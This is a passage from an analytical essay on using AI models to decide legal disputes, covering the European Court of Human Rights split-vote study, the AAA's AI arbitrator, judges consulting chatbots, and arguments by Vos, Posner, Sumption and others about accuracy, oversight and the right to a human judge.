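The European Court of Human Rights publishes how many judges voted each way, so researchers can compare a model's results with the judges' disagreements. Xu and colleagues (2024) collected the votes in about 11,000 cases for *Through the Lens of Split Vote*. The judges vote separately on each article of the European Convention that the applicant says the state violated. Of 17,604 such votes, about 7% were split.

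The researchers trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, on cases up to 2016 and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and the last row gives that gap after a standard correction that makes the model's probabilities less extreme:

| | Unanimous votes | Split votes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test | 1,463 | 112 |
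| F1 (out of 100) | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| Calibration error | 23 points | 30 points |
| Calibration error after correction | 3 points | 8 points |

The overall F1 was 68.0. The model did almost 16 points worse on split votes, but there were so few of them that they lowered the overall score by little more than a point.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much the facts of a case helped the model. They compared the probability it gave to the court's answer with the probability given by a copy that had never seen any facts. For unanimous votes, reading the facts multiplied that probability by about 1.7 on average. For split votes the factor was about 0.9, so the model did slightly worse with the facts than without them. A court couldn't use this measure to identify hard cases in advance, because calculating it requires the court's answer.

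The researchers also could not easily teach the model where judges would disagree. They trained another version on the vote shares, so that a 4–3 decision counted as 57% rather than a certainty. On split votes, its probabilities still differed from the judges' vote shares by about 41 percentage points, almost exactly the same as before, and its F1 fell to 46.2.

LegalBERT is far weaker than current language models, so these scores don't indicate how well a model available to a court today would perform. Split votes are also an imperfect sign of difficulty, since only one judge dissented in about 60% of the split votes in seven-judge chambers. When the vote was 4–3, the "correct" answer would have been reversed if one judge in the majority had switched sides, so part of the model's lower score may come from a less reliable answer key. The study also leaves out disputes over evidence, which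 this court largely does not resolve, so it can't show how a model would handle two conflicting accounts of a telephone call.

The study does show how hard it is to predict disagreement from a case's outward features. The researchers expected more disagreement in "key cases", which the court selects each year and which often raise new legal questions, but found slightly less. They found slightly more when the accused state was highly democratic. They also report more when the applicant was vulnerable, but their test statistic for that result, 1.89, would normally fall just short of significance.

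### Automating only the routine cases

If most errors fall on hard cases, an obvious proposal is to let a model decide the routine ones and leave the rest to judges. Courts already sort cases by difficulty. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, sends cases covered by its established case law to committees of three judges and others to chambers of seven. But judges still decide the routine cases there, and they can notice when a case isn't routine after all.

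Suppose a sorting system sends judges 80% of the hard claims and, by mistake, 10% of the routine ones. If 50 of 1,000 claims are hard, judges receive 135 claims, of which 40 are hard and 95 are routine. The model decides the other 865 and makes about 13 errors, compared with about 30 if it had decided all 1,000.

That calculation assumes the model correctly decides 60% of the ten hard claims that the sorting system missed. But the system missed them because they looked routine, and whatever made them look routine could mislead the model too. If the model got all ten wrong, it would make about 19 errors, and more than half would be in claims that the court had told the claimants were simple.

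A claim can look routine because a fact is missing. Suppose the court's online form asks Pell what she bought, what went wrong and whether she has a written contract. She answers that her shelves bowed under a record collection and that she has only a text message. Garside answers that he built shelves for books. Neither mentions the telephone call, because the form doesn't ask about it and Pell doesn't know that it matters legally. From those answers, she appears to have overloaded a bookcase. A judge could discover the difficulty by asking whether she had told Garside what the shelves were for, but that question belongs to the hearing that the sorting was supposed to make unnecessary.

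Sorting by the model's confidence would not solve this. A confident answer can rest on an incomplete file, and a strictly formalist model might have been very confident that the murderer in *Riggs* should inherit. A high confidence threshold may also leave judges with most of the work, since the forecasting model for American lawsuits gave very confident predictions for only about one document in twenty. A court could instead sort by criteria that officials can easily check, such as the sum at stake or whether the defendant responded. But a small claim can be hard, and a defendant may have failed to respond because the papers went to an old address.

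A court could have judges review a random sample of the model's decisions to look for missed cases. If the 865 claims included ten hard ones, a sample of 100 would miss all ten about 29% of the time. The judges would also have to speak to the parties, because rereading Pell's form wouldn't reveal a telephone call that nobody had mentioned.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers such cases, has built an AI system for two-party construction disputes that need no live hearing. The service opened on 3 November 2025, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports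 that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards. In its fact sheet *AI Arbitrator* (2025), the AAA answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the system suits complex or subjective cases.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides must agree to use the service, and a claim costs $2,500 to file. The parties submit their arguments and evidence in writing. The system summarises these, and each party can correct the summary. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons and selects a human arbitrator from the association's list. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. The rules call the system's output a "preliminary decision".

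Each party knows its own case, so letting the parties check the summaries is a good safeguard against omissions. But according to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the parties don't see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the draft award rests on a misreading of a contract, the human arbitrator has to catch it. After the award, the parties can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

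The law is unsettled on how much checking an arbitrator must do. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious signs, such as invented cases. The AAA's rules don't require the arbitrator to reach a view before reading the draft, so a signed award could reflect anything from a fresh decision to a quick read of the draft.

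The service sorts cases mainly by procedure. "Documents-only" describes how the parties present a dispute, not how difficult it is. For example, a builder may claim payment for extra work that the owner's site manager approved in conversation, and both companies may prefer written statements because a hearing costs too much. This case has two parties and no live witnesses, but like Pell's, it depends on a disputed conversation. The AAA can remove a case that doesn't fit the platform, but the rules set no criteria for doing so. They also limit the system and the human arbitrator to what the parties submit, and include no step for the arbitrator to request missing evidence.

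Both sides must agree to use the service, which offers some protection because a party that expects a difficult dispute can refuse. But companies that accept may have simpler disputes or trust each other more, so even an excellent record with them would be weak evidence of how the service would handle construction disputes in general, and weaker still for disputes involving consumers.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has published figures for speed and cost but not for accuracy. Its pre-launch fact sheet reported that early testing had cut time by 20–25% and cost by at least 35%. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the AAA's claim that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. At the midpoints, that is a reduction of more than 40%, about twice the time saving in the fact sheet. The AAA's *How Trust and Transparency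 Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* explains that the organisation monitors outcomes against those of experienced arbitrators. The rate of agreement, reported separately for simple and difficult disputes, would be more useful to a party choosing the service than the savings are.

The AI arbitrator had only one case on its docket when The Verge published its interview in February 2026. It had not issued an award by March, partly because both parties have to consent, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The published savings therefore came from tests, not completed cases. In June, the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* still described a documents-only process with a human arbitrator responsible for the award. Quinn Emanuel expected the system to cover other types of case later in 2026, and Bloomberg Government reports that the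 AAA eventually plans to include consumer and employment disputes. Those disputes would involve more people without lawyers, who are less likely to know which facts to submit.

### Constitutional questions

Constitutional law is very different from a documents-only building dispute. The text is often old and general, the precedents may conflict, and the judges may disagree about how to read the text. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action in university admissions. The models' answers were highly consistent with each other but changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. Both models reversed themselves in every case when given standard counterarguments that a first-year law student could produce.

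Two disputes and two old models are a small basis for a general conclusion. Newer models can be much steadier, as GPT-5.1 was when Suttle and Lillis argued against its rulings. But steadiness doesn't show which method of interpretation a model ought to follow, and whoever writes the prompt still has to choose one.

Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment". When people remove a value judgment from one stage of a decision, it reappears at another, where someone else may make it. Sorting cases moves judgment in the same way. An official who classes every claim without a written record as routine has judged how seriously the court should take spoken promises, for thousands of buyers, before any of them has spoken to a judge.

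Coan and Surden see more promise in research and editing, and in straightforward questions before busy lower courts. Surden argued in 2011 that scholars had largely overlooked areas of law that are much more determinate than others and better suited to computers. His argument supports automating clear questions, such as whether a claimant has paid the right fee, more than automating whole claims.

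### Judges and models on the same cases

Defenders of automation can reply that judges also do worse on hard cases, though the rule and standard groups in *Silicon Formalism* are only weak evidence of that. McCormack points out that appeal courts reverse a substantial number of rulings and that DNA evidence implies errors in 3–5% of criminal convictions. Coan and Surden insist that choosing between a person and a model requires comparing the two.

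The reply is right, but the comparison has to use the same cases. Suppose judges are right in 97% of routine cases and 65% of hard ones. They would then compare with the model like this:

| | Routine cases | Hard cases | Overall, 5% hard | Overall, 30% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 99% | 60% | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Judges | 97% | 65% | 95.4% | 87.4% |

A ministry that tested the model where 5% of cases were hard, but took the judges' figure from a court where 30% were, would find the model almost ten points better, even though the two are practically equal in the second court. Reversal rates have the same problem because they come from rulings that somebody thought worth appealing. They reflect judges' performance on unusually difficult cases, so they shouldn't be compared with a model's score on routine claims.

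Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights give a rough estimate of how often judges agree with the court in harder cases. In a seven-judge chamber, a randomly chosen judge agrees with the court 86% of the time when there is one dissenter, 71% in a 5–2 vote, and 57% in a 4–3 vote. Since about 60% of the chambers' split votes had one dissenter, a random member would match the majority in roughly 74% to 80% of split votes, compared with 100% of unanimous ones. So judges' agreement with the court also drops sharply, though these percentages aren't directly comparable to LegalBERT's F1 scores. The estimate also overstates how often a judge working independently would agree with the court, because each judge voted on the outcome and had discussed the case with the others.

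Defining hard cases as those on which judges split is also unfair to the judges, who are bound to do worse on cases chosen because judges disagreed about them. Choosing the cases that a model got wrong would be just as unfair to the model. A court could avoid both problems by having each judge in one group decide the same closed claims independently, and classing as hard the claims on which they disagreed. It would then give all the claims to the model and to a second group of judges, who would not know which had been classed as hard.

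## How the findings are used in arguments for and against automated decisions

Posner and Saran's two experiments gave the models the same materials the judges read, which makes the comparison fairer than in most studies. Journalists have also written about the results, and descriptions of the findings changed slightly with each retelling.

### From experiment to headline

In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did roughly the reverse. A *Washington Post* column, which the University of Chicago Law School excerpted, concluded that "legally irrelevant" factors seem to influence human judges more than they influence artificial intelligence. The columnist explained that the judges' results dated from 2016. But the experiment varied only one irrelevant factor, the defendant's character, and tested one model on one appeal, so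 "factors" and "artificial intelligence" make the finding sound much broader than it is. The conclusion also leaves out the precedent, which was legally relevant and had no detectable effect on the judges.

Some details also changed in the University of Chicago Law School's report of Posner's April 2026 lecture. It says the defendant's attributes influenced the judges "at the margins." The measured gap was 45 percentage points, which is large, although with so few judges the true effect could be much smaller. The report also says "AI models" applied the choice-of-law rules in the car accident case without a mistake. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did, but some other models in the experiment did not.

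In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 always chose the expected state's law on four variants of one legal question. Federal judges, working alone and under time pressure, chose it about half the time, and may sometimes have departed from it lawfully. This gives a ministry much less reason to replace anyone than the shorter claim that "GPT-5 outperforms federal judges" would.

Posner himself doubts that AI will replace judges, but he expects them to rely on it more and more without always admitting it publicly.

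### A judge asks chatbots about ordinary meaning

Some judges have tried informal experiments. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeal judge, consulted a language model about the meaning of "landscaping" in the 2024 trampoline case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. Newsom is a textualist, meaning that he reads a legal text by the ordinary meaning its words had for reasonable people at the time. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) summarises his reasons for thinking that models could help: they learn from everyday language, take account of context, are easy for anyone to use, and are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, provided the judge documents the research. He wrote this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, and the meaning of "landscaping" did not decide the case.

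Newsom used language models again in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the court had to decide whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would justify a longer sentence. Newsom asked three models several times what the phrase meant. In their answers, it consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some instrument, which matched the dictionaries and his own intuition.

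According to Pruss and Allen, Newsom then concluded that the longer sentence applied. That is puzzling, because a requirement of tangible force seems to favour a robber who only pointed a gun. But an appeal judge may have to follow an earlier ruling that reads a phrase broadly, even if he thinks its ordinary meaning is narrower. In any case, *Deleon* is a poor example of a court letting a language model decide.

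Pruss and Allen report that the legal scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert object to the method because they think we know too little about the models' training data to tell whether it represents ordinary speech. Lee and Egbert also point out that companies adjust models using feedback from workers, many of whom are not native English speakers, and that the effects are unpredictable. Repeating a question to three models, as Newsom did, guards against a fluke answer but not against a bias that all three share.

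Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried to check a model's answers against a survey of 2,800 English speakers about which objects count as vehicles, changing the prompt until the answers resembled the survey results. Pruss and Allen object that this only reconstructs a known answer. Their objection is reasonable, but a better test could address it. Researchers could settle on a prompt using the vehicle survey, then use it to ask the model about a different word and compare the answers with a new survey.

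Pruss and Allen's main objection would remain even with a better test. They accept for the sake of argument that a model could match public opinion very closely, but deny that its answer would settle what the law means. Textualists ask how a *reasonable* reader would understand the words, and deciding what is reasonable involves a value judgment. Judges also have to choose which context matters. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protected gay and transgender employees. Textualist judges reached opposite conclusions, partly because they disagreed about whether attitudes in 1964 helped to show what the words meant, a disagreement that even a perfect survey of 1964 opinion would not have resolved.

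Pruss and Allen add that a poll has no democratic authority to make law. If most people would fine a girl for riding a bicycle into a park that bans vehicles, that shows what those people think, including their prejudices. Voters gave a legislature the power to write the rule and a judge the job of applying it.

Newsom asked only that judges consider using models as one source among several. Kieffaber, in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, calls that claim modest and tentative, but thinks everybody can see that it leads to the question of why AI can't be the judge if judges can use it. Replacing the judge is a much larger step than consulting a model, because a judge who asks a model about one word still has to establish the facts, decide how much the answer matters and sign the ruling.

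Kieffaber also cites Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who gave Claude the cases from a recent US Supreme Court term. In Kieffaber's account, models often agree with the Court, and where they disagree, their answers are about as good as the Court's. By that standard, both agreement and disagreement count in a model's favour, so no result could count against it. Grimmelman and colleagues criticise Unikowsky for accepting the model's opinions because they read persuasively. His test would have been more convincing if lawyers had judged the disagreements without knowing which opinion came from the Court.

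### Kieffaber's perfect machine

Kieffaber's main argument does not rely on any experiment. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where people write the statutes and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI in advance whether something they plan to do is legal, and its answer binds it later. Kieffaber argues as follows:

1. The only ultimate aim of textualism is predictability.
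2. Judge.AI would be more predictable than any existing legal system.
3. So a textualist has to welcome Judge.AI.

He tells readers to assume that the machine works, so test results can neither refute nor support his argument. They can show how far a real system falls short of Judge.AI. A model whose ruling depends on the phrasing of the question can't offer perfect predictability, and an update between the citizen's question and the trial could change the answer that the citizen was promised would hold.

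The weak point in the argument is the claim about predictability. A program that always ruled for the seller would be perfectly predictable, but no textualist would want it. Kieffaber tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the result follow from the input by deduction. This excludes a despot who always favours himself, because he could change his mind, but it doesn't exclude the program, which can't. Kieffaber could answer that the result must follow from the words of the statute. That would require accuracy as well as predictability, and somebody would have to test the machine for accuracy.

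Judge.AI also works from "facts submitted to it". Before ordering her bookcase, Ruth Pell could have asked whether a joiner who knows about a record collection must build shelves that can hold it. A binding yes would have helped her, but it wouldn't have established whether Tom Garside knew about the records.

### Vos on small disputes

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was head of civil justice in England and Wales until autumn 2026, makes a more practical case. In April, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making “will be informed or directed by machines”*, he predicted that dedicated programs would decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges". In August, Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, said that litigants would probably come to trust machine decisions once they had proved at least as reliable as human ones. Many might then choose a decision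 in minutes, at little or no cost, over one that takes months or years. He thought machine decisions could start with questions that are largely calculation, such as damages for an injury or the value of a minority shareholding.

Vos cites eBay as evidence that people already accept automated decisions. He says it decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. This is good evidence that people tolerate such decisions, but little evidence that they are accurate, and an eBay buyer who loses may still be able to go to court. Vos drew a similar contrast in the April speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), where he said that a government might use AI to set a person's pension, but a final judicial decision is the last chance to challenge it.

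The prediction about reliability does not come from testing. Vos says in the August lecture that in most countries nobody has yet built the necessary dedicated models or tested them for reliability and bias.

Reporters relayed Vos's predictions with varying accuracy. IBTimes UK's *The AI Judge Is Coming* (2026) opens by warning that an "AI judge" could soon decide millions of small disputes. Vos had said that change would probably be slow at first and might then accelerate, and the only disputes he counted in millions were eBay's. Readers who saw only the IBTimes headline could easily have thought he was announcing a policy. The headline of Legal Futures' *Vos*, that humans are "likely to accept" AI judges for small disputes, is closer to what he said. The first sentence of Sinha's *UK judge says AI will decide cases* (2026) gives Vos's main condition, that machines must not decide cases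 without the parties' fully informed consent.

### Cheaper decisions and more of them

The argument that automated decisions would reduce cost and delay doesn't require a machine to be as accurate as a judge. Many people with good claims never go to court because it takes too long or costs too much, so without a machine they would get no decision.

Suppose that 100 buyers have good claims and another 100 have bad ones. Court is so troublesome that only 30 of the good claims and 10 of the bad ones get there. A free machine attracts 80 good claims and 60 bad ones:

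| Who decides | Buyers who rightly get their money | Sellers who wrongly have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, right 80% of the time | 24 | 2 |
| Free machine, right 60% of the time | 48 | 24 |
| Free machine, right 90% of the time | 72 | 6 |

Even the poor machine doubles the number of buyers who get what they are owed, but it also makes twelve times as many sellers pay money they don't owe. Most people would probably accept the good machine's trade-off. The argument from cost therefore depends heavily on accuracy, and a ministry that reports only savings and the number of claims decided leaves out accuracy. Vos says that people are already bringing more cases because language models help them, and he regards this as better access to justice. Whether it is depends partly on how many of the extra claims are valid.

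Advocates of automation also cite the noise in human decisions. This is a strong argument against being complacent about judges, but it doesn't show that a model's consistent answers are right.

Vos's requirement of consent would protect litigants from a bad machine, but the protection is weaker when the wait for a judge is long. If Pell can have a machine's decision today or a judge's in 18 months, she may choose the machine because she can't wait. A government that wanted people to accept machine decisions could therefore get their consent by appointing too few judges. Garside, by contrast, keeps the £1,400 while the claim waits, so he has little reason to agree to a faster decision.

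### Critics of machine judging

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that models are not yet fit to interpret law for judges, and they distinguish two problems. A method has a reliability gap if small changes to the prompt or the system produce different answers. It has an epistemic gap if it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. They give the example of surveying people who eat breakfast cereal to find out how hot the sun is. Even if the survey were enormous and perfectly repeatable, it would measure only what those people believe.

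Better results could close the reliability gap for a given model. Closing the epistemic gap requires both data and an argument about what the model's answers are evidence of. Grimmelman and colleagues think this may be possible and compare models with trademark surveys, which courts have come to accept. They take no position on whether judging requires moral faculties that a computer lacks.

They also claim, more boldly, that a model's interpretation differs in kind from a person's. People accept judicial opinions, they argue, because a judge has worked from the legal sources to a conclusion, and a model can produce the same sort of text without doing that work. Researchers could test part of this claim. If a model cites a contract clause as its reason for ruling for Garside, researchers can delete the clause and see whether the ruling changes. If it doesn't, the ruling did not depend on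 the clause. If models passed many such tests, the claim would be considerably weaker, though someone who thinks legitimacy requires a human reasoner would not be persuaded.

Posner listed a similar problem in his lecture among three obstacles to replacing judges. A model writes plausible arguments, but it isn't clear that these arguments produced its decision. But research in his own field has found the same problem in judges. In the original war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, which apparently influenced them a great deal. A lawyer can question a judge at the hearing, and colleagues and appeal courts can criticise her afterwards, but none of that guarantees an honest account of her motives.

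Another obstacle Posner raises is that models learn only the "official story" of law. This is in tension with his complaint about explanations. If judges' published reasons are often not their real ones, a model that decided by the published reasons would be more candid than the judges. Posner can reply that what judges leave out of their opinions includes experience and good sense as well as prejudice, and that a model trained on opinions misses all of it.

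His remaining obstacle is institutional. Judges work in a hierarchy of courts, deal with other jurisdictions and respond to political and social pressure. A model's score on a set of cases doesn't measure any of this, because each test case ends when the model gives its answer.

Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, objects to replacing human judges with AI because a machine lacks empathy. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his view that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter, and that judging can't be reduced to analytical logic. He accepts that AI can help judges work through large volumes of material, as in complex fraud cases.

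The war crimes experiment gives some support to Sumption's description of judges, but it also shows a drawback of the empathy he values. The judges treated the unsympathetic defendant worse, although his character was irrelevant to the legal issue. Anyone who wants empathy in judging has to explain how it will help a person who deserves mercy without harming one who is merely hard to like. Sumption's point is easier to defend when the legal question is about a person, such as whether Pell's account of the telephone call is sincere.

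Sumption also predicts that litigants will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human being, which conflicts with Vos's prediction that they will come to trust machines. A court could test Sumption's prediction by giving consenting litigants the same type of ruling, some from a judge and some from a model, and comparing how many in each group pay or appeal. The result might change as people get used to machines. Even if losing litigants readily accepted machine rulings, that wouldn't show that the rulings were right.

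### Official positions

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promises strict safeguards and robust testing in its October 2026 position statement. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement forbids using AI to decide a case or to displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges must check and approve any AI-generated material and remain fully accountable for it. They may use only approved tools, with web access disabled. The first trials focused on lower-risk work such as transcribing, summarising and building chronologies.

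On that account, a model could list the dates in Pell's file but couldn't decide whether to believe her about the telephone call. Whether it could recommend a result is less clear. A judge who reads a recommendation and then makes up her own mind has arguably kept her discretion, but if she nearly always follows the recommendation, she has kept it only formally.

The judiciary will also keep its approach under review as technology and experience develop. This leaves unclear why judges must decide. The reason may be that machines are not good enough yet, in which case better test results could eventually change the rule. But if the reason is that citizens are entitled to a judge, test results would affect only what help the judge gets.

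Sir Colin Birss, who issued the statement as lead judge for AI, became Master of the Rolls, Vos's old post, at the start of November. According to Scottish Legal News' *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*, he was scheduled to lecture on AI and legal reasoning on 20 November. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he uploads a judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot only after he has finished writing it, and asks for a check of clarity and consistency. He finds the tool sometimes wrong but often useful, and hinted that having it write rulings from scratch would go too far. This is one judge's experience, and it supports using a model as a proofreader but doesn't show whether his decisions are more often correct.

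Vos explains that the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats AI systems used in justice as high-risk, and that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee them effectively. The Act does not ban these systems from advising judges. EU data protection law separately gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

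Vos doubts that oversight will survive time pressure. He expects a judge who is sent 1,000 machine decisions for approval to end up approving them. Even at four minutes each, about what the Los Angeles attorneys spend on a debt file, reviewing them would take 67 hours. The Act's requirement therefore raises the question of how often judges with a realistic workload notice a wrong recommendation, which experiments can help to answer. A score for the model alone can't show whether anyone is overseeing it effectively.

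### Old failures and expected improvements

Sceptics often point to lawyers who filed invented citations. Vos calls this argument "entirely flawed", because a lawyer must check whatever goes out under her name, whether it came from a pupil or a machine. He is right about lawyers, but his answer relies on somebody checking, so it doesn't apply to a machine that issues final decisions. For such a machine, the rate of invention matters, and it varies greatly between models. Some of the newest models hardly ever invented a Thai statute, while GPT-5.1 invented more case citations than an earlier GPT-4o release. Anyone who argues from invented citations needs to say which model invented them and how often.

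Evidence of bias also goes out of date. Pruss and Allen cite many studies, some from as early as 2021, showing that language models reproduce sexism, racism and other prejudices. Those studies give a court good reason to test for bias, but they can't show how much bias remains in a model released in 2026. Vos replies that humans are biased too. That is true, but it doesn't settle the comparison, because one biased model could affect every court that uses it.

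Careful authors often limit their claims, but readers may drop those limits when citing them. Grimmelman and colleagues say "not yet", so a sceptic who cites them as proof that models can never interpret law is treating a finding about current systems as permanent. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, said in *Speech by the President of the King's Bench Division* (2025) that opaque machine decisions could undermine the law's legitimacy "if not properly regulated". Quoted without that condition, her warning sounds like an objection to any use of AI, although she also saw a real prospect of greater efficiency and access to justice.

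Advocates make the opposite mistake when they treat improvements they expect as if they had already happened. Vos says that models will inevitably get better, and Kieffaber sets his perfect judge in 2030. Both may be right that models will keep improving, since they have improved enormously since the first of these experiments. But a court that adopts a system in 2026 gets the 2026 version, with whatever faults it has. Vos himself warns against holding AI to a different standard from people. Successes and failures should also be held to the same standard, so someone who dismisses a model's failure as out of date shouldn't rely on a success from the same year.

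### Which arguments a better score could change

Suppose that a future model decided a large set of closed claims more accurately than a group of experienced judges, and that nobody could find a flaw in the test. Some of the arguments would be over, but others would hardly be affected:

| Argument | Made by | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the prompt alter the ruling | Grimmelman and colleagues | Stable answers across repeated and reworded questions |
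| Machines will decide routine cases as reliably as judges | Vos | Judges' and models' results on the same claims |
| A model's stated reasons may not explain its decision | Posner | Partly, tests that remove a stated reason |
| People won't accept losing to a machine | Sumption | Studies of litigants |
| A textualist must welcome a perfectly predictable judge | Kieffaber | Not test results, because he assumes that the machine works |
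| Public opinion about a word doesn't settle the law | Pruss and Allen | Not test results, because they assume that the model matches the public |
| Nobody should lose a human decision without consent and legislation | Vos | A change in the law or in what people think they owe each other |

Kieffaber supposes that the technology succeeds, as do Pruss and Allen, but they reach opposite conclusions. They disagree about what judges are for, which no experiment with a model can settle.

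The right to a human decision works in a similar way. Vos bases it on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". He thinks an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that others disagree. He also cites Australia's constitution, which requires a jury in trials on indictment for federal offences. A study showing that judges reach more accurate verdicts than juries would not allow an Australian court to try such a case without a jury, because the defendant's right doesn't depend on juries being more accurate.

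Accountability is partly separate from accuracy as well. If a court wrongly orders Garside to pay, he needs someone with the authority to hear his objection and correct the order, and the public needs to know who is responsible for the court. A more accurate model would make such errors rarer but would not meet either need. Legislators could assign the responsibility to a minister, a judge or a company, but they would have to do so deliberately. They would also have to decide whether to keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case, a question Vos raises.

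Test results still matter to people who defend these rights, because they show how many more wrong decisions would result from keeping human judges. If judges wrongly decided 200 of 1,000 small claims and a model wrongly decided 20, keeping judges would mean 180 more wrong decisions. Some people would accept that many more errors to have a human judge, at least where a person's liberty or children are at stake, while others would prefer the model for a dispute over furniture.
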